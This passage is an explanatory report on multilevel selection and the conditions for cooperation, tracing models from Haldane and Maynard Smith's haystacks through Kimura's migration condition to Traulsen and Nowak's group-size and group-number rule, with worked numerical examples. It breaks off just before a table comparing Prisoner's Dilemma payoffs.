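# Group Size, Group Number and the Conditions for Cooperation under Multilevel Selection

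## Selection within groups and selection among groups

Multilevel selection is natural selection that acts at the same time on individuals within a group and on whole groups. Selection at these two levels can act in opposite directions. Bacteria of the genus *Pseudomonas*, for example, secrete pyoverdine, a molecule that captures scarce iron for them and their neighbours. Producing it can take up to 15% of the energy needed to build a whole cell. Selection within a mixed culture favours bacteria that secrete nothing, because they take up the same iron and grow faster. But selection among cultures favours secretors where iron is scarce. Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019) report in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* that under these conditions a culture of secretors alone outgrows a culture of non-secretors alone.

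Whether the secretors survive depends on the benefit they provide, the cost they bear, the size of each group, the number of groups and how strongly the groups compete. In models of these conditions, a cooperator bears a cost to benefit others in its group, while a defector bears no cost but still receives benefits. Neither term implies intention, and "offspring" need not be biological. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish a genetic reading, in which successful types leave more descendants, from a cultural one, in which others imitate successful behaviour. The cultural reading fits when the groups are companies rather than colonies.

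### The donation game

The simplest model of the conflict is the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two individuals meet. Each either cooperates, paying c to give its partner b, or defects, paying and giving nothing. The benefit b is larger than the cost c. With b = 5 and c = 0.5, the payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
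| Cooperator | b − c = 4.5 | −c = −0.5 |
| Defector | b = 5 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting pays 0.5 more. But two cooperators earn 4.5 each and two defectors earn nothing, which is the dilemma.

Now let a whole group play, with every member meeting every other equally often, and let payoffs add to a baseline number of offspring. If cooperators make up a share x of a large group, a defector collects bx on average and a cooperator bx − c. The benefit reaches both types alike, so it drops out of the comparison and only the cost remains. Cremer and colleagues write the resulting rate of change as

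dx/dt = −c x(1 − x)

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture, so cooperators decline towards zero however large b is, and the group's average payoff, (b − c)x, declines with them. Richard Dawkins called this problem "subversion from within", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* repeats the phrase.

The donation game does not describe every shared good. Budding yeast secretes an enzyme that splits table sugar into simpler sugars, and 99% of the product drifts off to neighbouring cells. Although this resembles a donation game, Cremer and colleagues cite experiments by Gore and collaborators which found that each additional amount of sugar speeds growth by less. As a result, cheating is the better strategy when others cooperate, but not always when others cheat too. Cooperation can then survive in one mixed population without competition among groups,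 so it is easier to sustain than in the donation game.

### Two groups of ten

Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with 8 cooperators and one with 2. Each defector leaves 1 + 5x offspring, where x is the fraction of its group that cooperates, and each cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer than a defector in the same group.

| | Cooperators before | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Cooperators after |
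|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative group | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4.5 | 5 | 36 of 46 (78%) |
| Selfish group | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Both together | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 39 of 65 (60%) |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because the cooperative group leaves 46 offspring and the selfish group only 19, so most of the next generation comes from the group where cooperators were common. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes the same effect for microbes that go through cycles of seeding, growth and pooling. A strain's share can fall in every patch and still rise after pooling, provided that its initial share in a patch correlates strongly enough with the patch's final size.

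The gain does not last by itself. If the two groups stay apart and keep growing by the same rule, the overall share of cooperators rises to about 71% by the fourth generation. By then nearly everyone alive belongs to the cooperative group, so the overall share follows that group's internal decline. It drops below the original 50% in the twelfth generation and keeps falling. If everyone instead mixes after the first generation and splits into groups that are each 60% cooperators, the share starts falling at once, from 60% to about 57%, because no group is more cooperative than any other.

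### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1972 separates the two effects. For groups it reads

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the cooperators' share of a group, w is the number of offspring the group leaves per member, and Δp is the change in p inside the group. A bar marks an average over the whole population, and E means an average over groups. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. *The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the covariance as the change caused by selection between groups, and E(w Δp) as the change caused by selection between individuals within groups.

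In the example, the two groups leave 4.6 and 1.9 offspring per member, an average of 3.25. The covariance is 0.405 and the within-group term is −0.08. Dividing both by 3.25 gives a gain of about 12.5 percentage points from selection among groups and a loss of about 2.5 points from selection within them. The net gain is 10 points, from 50% to 60%.

The equation holds for any population because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Critics, among them the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is one but does not consider this a flaw, because much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more revealing way. He also concedes that the general form of the equation covers only one step and lacks the information needed to follow a population through many, which is the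 limit that matters most here. Calculating the next generation's covariance requires a model of how groups form, grow and die.

Even so, the split shows how much groups must differ. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) divides the total variance in a trait into variance among groups and variance within them, and uses the fraction among groups as the weight of group-level selection. That fraction also measures relatedness, or how much more the members of a group resemble each other than they resemble the population at large. With the offspring numbers used above, cooperators gain overall only if the fraction exceeds c/b, which is 10%. In the two starting groups it was 36%.

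Random sorting gives a useful benchmark. When many groups of ten form at random from a large pool, on average one tenth of the variance lies among them, so the cooperators' share does not change. In random groups of five the fraction is one fifth, and a 60% share rises to about 63% in a generation. In groups of twenty it is one twentieth, and a 60% share falls to about 58%. The most basic reason group size matters is that small groups differ more from one another by chance.

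The rule 1 + 5x, however, counts the cooperator itself among those who benefit, and in a group of ten it gets back exactly the 0.5 it gave up. In the donation game, the giver gets nothing back. If groups then form at random and mix again every generation, a cooperator meets no more cooperators than a defector does, so it does worse by the amount it gives up. For cooperators to gain, groups must differ by more than they would by chance. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* illustrates this stricter case with a cooperator that leaves one offspring and enables every other member to leave one more, and a cheater that leaves two and helps nobody. Cooperators can gain overall when groups differ widely in their make-up, but not when the groups are alike.

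Selection among groups therefore needs a continuing source of differences between them. Cremer and colleagues' main criticism of general theories of group selection is that groups grow alike as defectors come to dominate, and the theories do not explain what would make them differ again. One source is the founding of new groups by a few individuals. Another is population collapse. In the simulated bacteria of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, cheaters spread, the shared good runs short and the population thins out. The sparse groups that remain vary more, and some happen to contain only cooperators. Those groups grow large and restore the population, until cheaters invade again. A third source is chance in births and deaths within small groups, and studying it requires a stochastic model.

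### The Moran process, drift and weak selection

The equation for dx/dt describes an infinitely large population, in which chance averages out. In a finite group, even a costly trait can spread to every member by chance. The standard model for this is the Moran process, which game theorists borrowed from population genetics. At each step, one of the N individuals is chosen to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness, and one is chosen to die, with equal probability for all. A copy of the parent replaces the individual that dies, so N stays constant. Without mutation, the process can end only when a single type is left.

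The fixation probability is the chance that the descendants or copies of one newcomer take over the whole population. For a neutral newcomer, whose fitness equals everyone else's, it is 1/N, because the whole population eventually descends from one of its present N members and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. Traulsen and Hauert derive this value from a more general formula, which uses the odds of losing one copy against gaining one at each stage of the newcomer's spread. For a neutral type these odds are always even. With m groups of n members each, N = nm, so the neutral value is 1/(nm).

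Change that comes from chance and not from differences in success is called drift. Its force depends heavily on numbers. For a newcomer with constant relative fitness f, Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, give the exact fixation probability, which in this notation is

(1 − 1/f) / (1 − 1/f^N)

A newcomer with a 10% disadvantage (f = 0.9) takes over a population of 10 about 6% of the time, not far below the 10% chance of a neutral newcomer. In a population of 100, its chance is about 3 in a million. Drift can also eliminate beneficial traits. A newcomer with a 10% advantage in a population of 100 still dies out ten times in eleven.

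Drift within small groups helps cooperation because it renews the differences among groups. Chance occasionally fills a group of ten with cooperators and fills other small groups with defectors, but it produces almost no such variation among large groups. Group-level drift is likewise stronger when there are few groups. Chance then strongly affects which groups survive, and a cooperative group can die out through bad luck.

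Exact formulas become unwieldy once fitness depends on who else is in the population, so most results assume weak selection: fitness equals 1 plus s times the payoff, with s very small. For a newcomer with a constant advantage s, the fixation probability is then roughly 1/N + s/2. Putting the donation game into Sample and Allen's general formula gives, for a lone cooperator in one large mixed population of defectors,

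1/N − sc/2

The benefit b again drops out, so a cooperator does worse than a neutral newcomer whatever the value of b. Cooperation can be favored only if competition among groups outweighs this disadvantage.

"Weak" here means weak relative to population size. For a 10% advantage in a population of 100, the approximation gives the newcomer a 6% chance of taking over, where the exact answer is 9%. Sample and Allen show that the order of the two simplifications also matters. If the population becomes very large before selection becomes weak, the newcomer's chance is close to s, not 1/N + s/2. For some games, even the condition for beating a neutral newcomer changes with the order. A threshold derived under weak selection is therefore a poor guide where differences in success are large.

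### Three questions about cooperation

Research on multilevel selection contains several "conditions for cooperation", and they are conditions for different things.

Some conditions for cooperation concern whether a single cooperator is more likely than a neutral newcomer to take over a finite population. The rule b/c > 1 + n/m, which dates from 2006, is one such condition. In a population of 100, a neutral newcomer has a 1% chance of taking over, so a cooperator with a 1.1% chance meets the standard even though it fails almost every time. A related test compares the chance that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors with the chance that one defector takes over a population of cooperators. Traulsen and Hauert note that if the first chance is higher and new types arise rarely, the population spends more time in the cooperative state than in the defecting one.

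Other conditions concern whether cooperation persists in an infinite population, with so many groups that chance does not affect the outcome. The neutral value 1/N is then zero and cannot serve as a benchmark, so the relevant measure is the share of cooperators at which the population settles. Cooperators can persist alongside defectors. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* presents a two-level model in which the emergence of cheaters can even be essential to the cooperators' long-term survival.

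Cooperation can persist even when groups do much worse than they would if every member cooperated. With the offspring numbers used above, a group of cooperators leaves 5.5 offspring per member and a group of defectors leaves 1. If cooperation persists at a steady 20% in every group, the figure is 1.9. Explaining persistence is enough for a biologist who wants to know why the trait exists, but judging the benefits of cooperation also requires comparing 1.9 with 5.5 and asking whether stronger competition among groups would close the gap.

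## 1932 to 1983: how small and how isolated groups had to be

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1932) was among the first to estimate how small a group must be for cooperation to spread. In *The Causes of Evolution*, he considered a gene for altruism in a population divided into tribes. A tribe grows faster the more altruists (cooperators) it contains, but each cooperator leaves fewer descendants than a defector in the same tribe. Suppose a cooperator leaves 1 + bx − c offspring, where x is the share of cooperators in its tribe, as in the example of two groups of ten. The number of cooperators then rises only while x exceeds c/b. A single mutant in a tribe of n members has a share of 1/n, so cooperators increase from the start only if n is smaller than b/c, which is ten when b = 5 and c = 0.5. In a larger tribe, the first cooperators have to reach the critical share by luck, which Haldane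 thought quite possible when n is small and very unlikely when it is large.

This test concerns the number of cooperators, which can rise while their share falls. In a tribe of five with one cooperator, growing by the same rule, the expected number of cooperators rises from 1 to about 2.1 in three generations, while their share falls from 20% to about 8%. Because that share is below the critical 10%, their number then falls too. Hamilton (1963) raised this objection to Haldane's model in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*. The number of copies of the gene must eventually follow its frequency down to zero, unless something periodically reassorts the tribes and concentrates the altruists again.

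Haldane had seen part of the problem and suggested that the splitting of tribes could solve it. A growing tribe eventually splits, and occasionally one part gets most of the altruists. After several such splits, a tribe might consist of altruists alone. This also depends heavily on tribe size. If half of a tribe of six are altruists and it divides at random into two threes, the two types separate completely one time in ten. If half of a tribe of twenty are altruists and it divides at random into two tens, they do so about once in 92,000 times. Even in a tribe of pure altruists, a mutation back to selfishness can arise and is likely to spread. Haldane therefore doubted that many genes for absolute altruism are common in humans.

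Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics, relied on drift instead. *Wright (1945) on group selection* (2012) reproduces a 1945 passage in which he observed that a mutation that helps the group but harms the individual carrying it tends to disappear from a large interbreeding population. In a small, completely isolated group, the mutation may take over by chance, but it cannot spread from there without migration. With some migration, groups that happen to become altruistic can send out more migrants than others. Wright's scheme requires enough migration to spread the trait, but not so much that defectors enter the groups where it has taken hold.

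### Wynne-Edwards and the early objections

Neither argument attracted much attention until the Scottish zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards published *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* in 1962. He claimed that animals limit their own breeding to keep their population from exhausting its food, and he interpreted a vast range of social behaviour as a way of doing this. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 4*, he knew that less prudent individuals might exploit this restraint, but thought that selection between groups would easily prevail. Wynne-Edwards's book contained no calculation to support this.

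Critics objected to the missing mechanism and the slowness of the process. Hamilton argued that group selection is inevitably slow compared with the changes individual advantage produces at the same time, and that biologists should treat such explanations with reserve until mathematical models supported them. George Williams, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), argued partly from simplicity that there is no need to invoke selection among groups if selection among individuals can explain a trait. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* (2012) describes Williams's case as advocacy that mixed this argument with fossil evidence and general doubts about the practical importance of group selection. Neither line of criticism ruled out cooperation in groups that were small or isolated enough, but both left open how small or how isolated the groups had to be.

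### The haystack model

In *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), the British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith accepted that behaviour helps to regulate animal numbers and asked whether group selection was likely to have produced that behaviour. He proposed a model and listed three requirements, which *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* quotes. Groups must be reproductively isolated for a time, because selection eliminates the restrained type from mixed groups. One or a few founders must start each group, or groups made up only of restrained individuals would never arise. And a group that outgrows its food supply must not immediately move into its neighbours' territory, or the restrained neighbours would lose their advantage.

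The model, as Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8* describes it, is about mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female settles each haystack, bringing four copies of the relevant gene, two of her own and two from her mate. Each copy is either docile or aggressive. Her descendants breed in the haystack for several generations. If any of the four copies was aggressive, the aggressive type has completely replaced the docile type by the end of that time. A haystack that started with four docile copies stays docile and produces more mice. All the mice then leave, mate across the whole population and settle new haystacks.

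These assumptions lead directly to a condition. Let p be the docile share of the gene pool, and let an all-docile haystack produce K times as many mice as any other. With random mating, a fraction p⁴ of haystacks start with four docile copies. The docile share of the next pool is therefore Kp⁴ / (Kp⁴ + 1 − p⁴), which is larger than p only if

K > (1 + p + p² + p³) / p³

| Docile share of the gene pool | Haystacks that start all docile | Output ratio K needed for docility to gain |
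|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | more than 1,111 |
| 50% | 1 in 16 | more than 15 |
| 90% | about 2 in 3 | more than 4.7 |

Even when almost every mouse is docile, a haystack of docile mice must produce more than four times as many mice as the other haystacks. A rare docile gene has practically no chance of spreading. Maynard Smith concluded that aggressiveness almost always wins, and that Hamilton's theory of help among relatives explained altruism better. In an interview with Web of Stories, he recalled that the name for that theory, kin selection, came from an evening's discussion in Oxford with David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain, who all agreed that Wynne-Edwards was wrong.

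The assumption that most weakens the case for cooperation is that defectors completely take over each mixed haystack. This makes selection within groups as strong as possible, whatever cooperation costs. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson replaces this assumption with an ordinary benefit and cost. Defectors then spread gradually, so the outcome depends on how long the mice stay in the haystack. In Wilson's illustration, a haystack where one gene copy in four is altruistic at the start still has 8% altruistic copies after ten generations, and it might produce 40% more mice than a wholly selfish one.

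With those figures, a rare altruistic gene would decline. One altruistic founding copy would account for 8% of an output of 1.4, or 0.112, while a copy in a wholly selfish haystack accounts for a quarter of an output of 1, or 0.25. For the gene to spread, such a mixed haystack would have to produce more than 3.1 times as many mice as a selfish one. Faster dispersal or a lower cost would reduce the loss within the haystack and therefore the required advantage. Under complete takeover, no benefit to a mixed haystack could help, because none of its altruists survive to disperse. Wilson published a revised model in 1986 and reports that altruism can evolve in it with reasonable values of b and c, even from a low starting frequency.

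Gregory Pollock made a related criticism in 1989. If one mutant cheater always converts its whole group, group selection can work only if groups with cheaters die out as fast as cheaters appear. Pollock also complained that critics had tested Wynne-Edwards against a world of separate groups, when Wynne-Edwards had studied populations spread continuously over an area. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* replies that Maynard Smith argued that the proposed selection would require such isolation, without attributing it to Wynne-Edwards. On that reading, the haystacks were meant to favour group selection. The way they are founded and kept apart does favour it, but what happens inside them does not.

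### Levin and Kilmer's simulations

In the haystack model the whole population mixes at regular intervals, but the models of the early 1970s mostly returned to Wright's picture of lasting groups in fixed places, connected by a few migrants. In these models, as Wilson (1976) describes them in *A Theory of Group Selection*, individual selection acts against altruists in every group, so altruism can take over a group only by drift. Selfish groups overuse their resources and go extinct more often, and migrants from altruistic groups can then settle the empty places.

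Bruce Levin and William Kilmer simulated this process on a computer in their 1974 paper, *Interdemic selection and the evolution of altruism*. They modeled a set of small interbreeding groups in which the altruistic gene reduced an individual's success but made its group less likely to die out. Random sampling of genes caused drift in each group, migrants carried genes between groups, and colonists from the surviving groups refilled vacant sites. A simulation could follow all these processes together, which the simple formulas of the time could not.

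Altruism could spread only in a narrow range of conditions. Groups generally needed an effective size well below 25, and usually closer to 10. Effective size is the number of breeding individuals that would produce the observed amount of drift, and it is often smaller than a head count. Migration could rarely exceed 5% per generation, which is one migrant every two generations in a group of ten.

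Wilson reported the consensus of the mid-1970s that small groups, strong isolation and frequent extinction seldom occur together in nature, except perhaps while a species is colonising new places, but did not accept that this made group selection weak. Many animals and plants spend most of their lives in one small area and mix widely only when they disperse. For selection to favour altruism in this setting, as in the donation game with regular mixing, groups only have to differ by more than they would by chance, and drift does not have to fill whole groups with altruists.

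Wilson gives the example of insects whose larvae share a patch of food. Females arrive at random, each lays e eggs, and the larvae mix. To simplify the genetics, Wilson treats every larva as the same type as its mother. An altruistic larva has at least e − 1 altruistic siblings in its patch, so selection can favour its behaviour if the cost is less than e − 1 times the benefit to each recipient. With ten eggs per female, the cost can be almost nine times that benefit, however many females share the patch. Large groups are no obstacle in this case because large families keep the patches different from one another. The limits that Levin and Kilmer found apply to groups that rely on drift for their differences.

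### Kimura's condition

A mathematical condition for altruism to spread can show directly how a change in one parameter compensates for a change in another, whereas simulations only show where altruism spread for the values tried. Kenichi Aoki sought such a condition in *A condition for group selection to prevail over counteracting individual selection* (1982), and in 1983 Egbert Leigh and Motoo Kimura each published an analysis of the same conflict between group and individual selection. Kimura's condition is the easiest to calculate with.

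Kimura considered infinitely many groups, each with the same number of breeding members, and followed how the groups are distributed according to x, the altruistic gene's share of a group. Migration pulls each group's x towards the average x̄, drift scatters it, and individual selection lowers it at the rate sx(1 − x). Groups with an above-average share multiply at the rate C(x − x̄), at the expense of the others. There is also a little mutation in both directions, so neither type ever disappears completely. In the notation used here, the outcome depends on the sign of

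D = C/v − 4ns

Altruism predominates if D is positive and becomes rare if D is negative. The terms are:

- C is the strength of competition among groups. If C = 0.05, a group of pure altruists multiplies faster than a group with none by 5 percentage points per generation.
- v is the migration rate, the share of a group that migrants replace in each generation.
- n is the number of breeding members in a group.
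- s is the individual disadvantage of altruism, counted for each copy of the gene. If s = 0.01, one copy reduces its carrier's success by 1%.

Kimura wrote the same expression as c/m − 4Ns. This report uses different letters because c already stands for the cost of cooperating, m for the number of groups and N for the size of the whole population.

The condition can be recovered from the Price equation. Drift makes groups differ and migration makes them alike again. When selection is weak, the two balance at a point where the fraction of the variance that lies among groups is

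F = 1 / (1 + 4nv)

The factor 4 appears because each individual carries two copies of every gene. Competition among groups raises the altruistic share in proportion to CF, while selection within groups lowers it in proportion to s(1 − F). The share rises if CF > s(1 − F), which simplifies to C/s > 4nv. Multiplying both sides by s/v gives C/v > 4ns, or D > 0.

Suppose that C = 0.05 and s = 0.01:

| Breeding members n | Migration v | C/v | 4ns | D | Result |
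|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 5 | 2 | 3 | altruism predominates |
| 200 | 1% | 5 | 8 | −3 | altruism becomes rare |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | altruism becomes rare |

In the first case a third of the variance lies among groups, and in the second only a ninth. At 1% migration, the borderline group size is 125. This limit changes with the migration rate, because group size and migration enter the condition only through their product nv, the number of migrants that arrive in a group per generation. With these values of C and s, altruism predominates if fewer than 1.25 migrants arrive per generation. It can therefore predominate in groups of 1,000 that receive one migrant per generation, but not in groups of 20 that receive two.

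This also helps explain the narrow range in Levin and Kilmer's results, although their groups competed in a more complicated way. With 5% migration, C must be more than twice s for groups of 10, more than five times s for groups of 25, and more than twenty times s for groups of 100.

The condition can also be written in terms of the donation game. If benefits and costs are small and groups are not tiny, C is b − c. A cooperator carries two copies of the gene, so s is half of c. D is then positive when

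b/c > 1 + 2nv

The values in the table correspond to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.5. With 1% migration, the required ratio is 2 for groups of 50 and 5 for groups of 200, and with 10% migration it is 11 for groups of 50. Without migration, any benefit larger than the cost is enough, because drift eventually makes every group uniform and only competition among groups remains.

The examples favor altruism by letting groups gain 5% per generation from it, although groups usually live much longer than their members and so replace each other more slowly. Leigh's *When does the good of the group override the advantage of the individual?* accounts for this by counting migrants over the lifetime of a group. It concluded that selection among groups generally prevails only if groups exchange fewer than one successful migrant per group lifetime and the founders of each new group come from a single parent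 group. Founders from many groups would average out the differences that selection among groups depends on.

Kimura's condition leads to a similar figure. Suppose that a group lasts T generations and that selection is equally strong at both levels, meaning that altruism benefits a group over its lifetime as much as it harms an individual over one generation. Then C is s/T, and D is positive only if nvT, the number of migrants a group receives in its lifetime, is below one quarter. A group of 50 that lasts twenty generations with 1% migration receives ten migrants.

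### Where the assumptions fail

Kimura's calculation assumes that the cost s is the same in every group and that a group's advantage grows in proportion to its share of altruists. Repeated interactions can break both assumptions. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) analyses games of many rounds, in which altruists decide whether to cooperate again based on earlier results. Altruists among defectors can stop after a small loss, while those in a sufficiently cooperative group benefit round after round. In these games, altruism can spread in large groups under weak selection, even when migration is substantially higher than 1/n, or more than one migrant per generation. The paper criticises earlier researchers for concentrating on games in which each additional cooperator adds the same benefit, and for taking the resulting limits to be general.

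The older limits have held up better for costly behaviour without such a safeguard. Agner Fog (2026), in *Simulation of group selection models*, simulated haystacks, lasting groups with selective extinction or migration, and groups that fight over shifting territories. Fog varied the parameters to find where altruists take over, die out or persist alongside non-altruists. The conditions for altruism were very restrictive. Fog judges that insects with sterile workers, some parasites and a few other species meet them, but that humans and most other group-living animals probably never did. Fog attributes human altruism to cultural mechanisms such as norms, reputation, rewards and punishments. Some of these penalise defection, so they can change s itself.

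Assuming infinitely many groups turns the problem into an equation for a smooth distribution of groups. Shimakura (1985), in *Existence and uniqueness of solutions for a diffusion model of intergroup selection*, proved that this equation has solutions and, under a stronger assumption, only one. But having infinitely many groups also removes group-level drift, so D depends on group size but not on group number, and has the same value for five groups as for five thousand. A rule that included both numbers did not appear until 2006, and the continuum equations that followed from 2010 again assumed very many groups.

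## 2006: a rule linking benefit, cost, group size and group number

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, analysed a population with a finite number of groups of finite size. Their best-known result is the condition for cooperation b/c > 1 + n/m, where b is the benefit, c the cost, n the group size and m the number of groups. Cooperation is therefore easier when groups are small and when there are many of them. This form of the condition assumes that m is large. When there are only a few groups, the full condition is a good deal stricter.

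### The model, one birth at a time

The population consists of m groups, each with between one and n members. The members of a group play the donation game with one another, and an individual's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff. Here w is the intensity of selection, not the number of offspring as in the Price equation. At w = 0 everyone is equally fit, and at w = 1 fitness is simply the payoff. Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008), in *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity*, set out what happens in each time step:

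1. One individual from the whole population reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness. The offspring is of the same type and joins its parent's group.
2. If the group still has no more than n members, the step ends there.
3. If the group has outgrown n, it splits in two with probability q, and its members go to one half or the other at random. Some other group, picked at random, disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m.
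4. If the overfull group does not split, which has probability 1 − q, one of its members dies at random instead.

Only individuals have payoffs and reproduce in this model, but groups still compete because a group with fitter members has more births, fills up sooner and splits more often. With b = 5, c = 0.5 and w = 0.1, everyone in an all-cooperator group has a fitness of 1.35, and everyone in an all-defector group has 0.9, so the cooperative group splits 1.5 times as often. Within a mixed group, defectors are fitter than cooperators. For example, a lone cooperator among nine defectors has a fitness of 0.85, while each defector has about 0.96.

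Kimura had to add the strength of group competition, C, as a separate quantity. In the 2006 model, it follows from the benefit b and the cost c, since the same payoffs drive selection at both levels.

### Deriving the rule

The model is too hard to solve exactly when mixed groups split, so Traulsen and Nowak worked out the case in which q is very small. A full group then goes through about 1/q births before it splits. With q = 0.001, that is 1,000 births, whereas a neutral newcomer that takes over a group of ten does so in about 100. A group therefore almost always contains a single type by the time it splits. A new cooperator's descendants must first take over its own group, and then that group's descendants must take over the population. Each takeover is a Moran process, so the overall fixation probability is the product of the two processes' fixation probabilities.

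Consider the newcomer's own group. To take over, its type must go from one copy to n, which involves n − 1 stages. Suppose that at each stage the odds of losing a copy against gaining one are 1 + e, where e is small. The chance of getting all the way is then about

(1/n)[1 − e(n − 1)/2]

In a group with j cooperators, a cooperator meets j − 1 others of its type and a defector meets j. The cooperator's payoff is therefore lower by c, the cost it pays, and by a further b/(n − 1), because it cannot help itself. That difference is the same at every stage, and multiplying it by w gives e. The chance that one cooperator takes over its group is

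(1/n)[1 − (b + cn − c)w/2]

Now consider the competition among groups. Everyone in an all-cooperator group earns b − c and everyone in an all-defector group earns nothing, so e is −w(b − c), and there are m − 1 stages. The chance that one cooperative group takes over the population is

(1/m)[1 + (b − c)(m − 1)w/2]

Multiplying the two, and dropping the term in w² because w is small, gives

(1/nm)[1 + ((b − c)(m − 2) − cn)w/2]

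A neutral newcomer's chance is 1/(nm). The cooperator does better if (b − c)(m − 2) is larger than cn, which rearranges to

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2)

When m is large, subtracting 2 makes hardly any difference, and the condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m.

The derivation also shows why group size and group number have opposite effects on cooperation. Each extra member of a group adds a stage that the cooperator has to get through at a disadvantage, while each extra group adds a stage at which the cooperator has the advantage.

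### How far off the short form is

For groups of ten, the two versions give these thresholds:

| Number of groups m | Short form, 1 + n/m | Full condition, 1 + n/(m − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.33 | 11 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With a hundred groups, either form of the rule can be used. With three groups of ten, the short form understates the required benefit by a factor of two and a half. The donation game with b = 5 and c = 0.5 has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, so under the short form selection would favour cooperators in these three groups, but it actually works against them. Selection does favour cooperators if there is a fourth group.

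The full condition can also be read as a limit on group size:

n < (b/c − 1)(m − 2)

Each group after the second raises the limit on group size by b/c − 1 members. That is nine members when b/c is 10, and two and a half when it is 3.5, the ratio in the examples of Kimura's condition. At 3.5, groups of 50 would require at least 23 competing groups even without migration, whereas Kimura's condition sets no limit on group size when there is no migration.

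With two groups the limit is zero, so no benefit is large enough, because the benefit cancels out. Competition between two groups has only one stage, over which the cooperator gains in proportion to b − c. Within its own group it loses in proportion to b − c + cn. The b in this loss comes from the help a cooperator cannot give itself, which is b/(n − 1) at each of n − 1 stages, or b in total. A larger benefit therefore makes the cooperator's group more successful and, by the same amount, makes the cooperator less likely to take over that group. The net loss is cn, whatever the benefit.

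### Frequent splitting

These results hold when groups rarely split. Traulsen and Nowak also simulated the model with w = 0.1, comparing q = 0.001 with q = 1, where a group splits every time it outgrows its limit. Frequent splitting lowered the threshold, and two groups could be enough for cooperation.

Traulsen and colleagues give two reasons. First, when groups split often, many of them have not yet grown back to full size, so the typical group is smaller than n. Second, mixed groups also split, so cooperators can end up with a group of their own without first displacing every defector in the old one. For example, a single cooperator makes up 9% of an overfull group of eleven. If that group divides into five and six, the cooperator makes up 20% or 17% of its new group, and the other group contains only defectors. Haldane had hoped that the splitting of tribes would concentrate cooperators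 by chance in the same way.

How much q matters in practice depends on how groups split. A bacterial colony that breaks apart whenever it gets too large has a q close to 1. The formula is a better guide for groups that outlive many generations of their members, and it requires a higher benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation than is needed when q is close to 1.

### Migration and further levels

Migration undermines the argument that groups contain a single type when they split. Suppose that each offspring moves to a random group with probability v instead of staying with its parent. In the 1/q births between splits, a full group then sends out z = v/q migrants on average. Most of them leave no lasting descendants, but a defector that arrives among cooperators is more likely to take over than a cooperator that arrives among defectors. For many groups and little migration, Traulsen and Nowak's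 condition becomes

b/c > 1 + z + n/m

Each migrant per group lifetime adds one to the required benefit-to-cost ratio. At a ratio of 10, if there are very many groups, cooperation could still be favored with almost nine migrants per group lifetime. In groups of ten, about one migrant in ten takes over the group it enters, so this limit amounts to just under one takeover per group lifetime. With these values, the limit is close to the one Leigh reached by a different method in 1983.

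The short form is again too generous when groups are few. If the terms that vanish for large m are kept, the condition is

b/c > 1 + (z + n/m) / (1 − 2/m − z/(nm))

For ten groups of ten that each send out five migrants per lifetime, the short form gives a minimum benefit-to-cost ratio of 7, and the longer form gives 9. At a ratio of 10, the longer form allows 5.7 migrants per lifetime, while the short form allows eight. The longer form's denominator reaches zero when z equals n(m − 2), and beyond that point no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation.

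Traulsen and Nowak extended the model to more than two levels as well. Suppose that groups belong to clusters, which split and replace one another more rarely still. The fixation probability gets one more factor of the same kind, and if there are k clusters of m groups each, the condition for a cooperator to beat a neutral newcomer is

b/c > 1 + n/(m + k − 3)

For four groups of ten, the threshold was 6. With three such clusters competing, it falls to 3.5, but if the same twelve groups all competed directly with one another, it would be 2. A further level of competition helps cooperators when it brings in more groups, but sorting existing groups into clusters does not help, because it leaves fewer stages at which cooperation is an advantage.

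### When cooperators and defectors both beat a neutral newcomer

In the donation game, comparing a cooperator with a neutral newcomer gives the same result as comparing it with a defector. If a single cooperator's chance of taking over is above 1/(nm), the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators is below it, because a defector's payoff is higher by c whatever the partner does. In other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does, so the two comparisons can give different results.

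Write R for the payoff when both cooperate, P for when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A common textbook choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. With eight groups of eight, the weak-selection formulas of Traulsen and colleagues give the following changes relative to a neutral newcomer, whose chance is 1/64:

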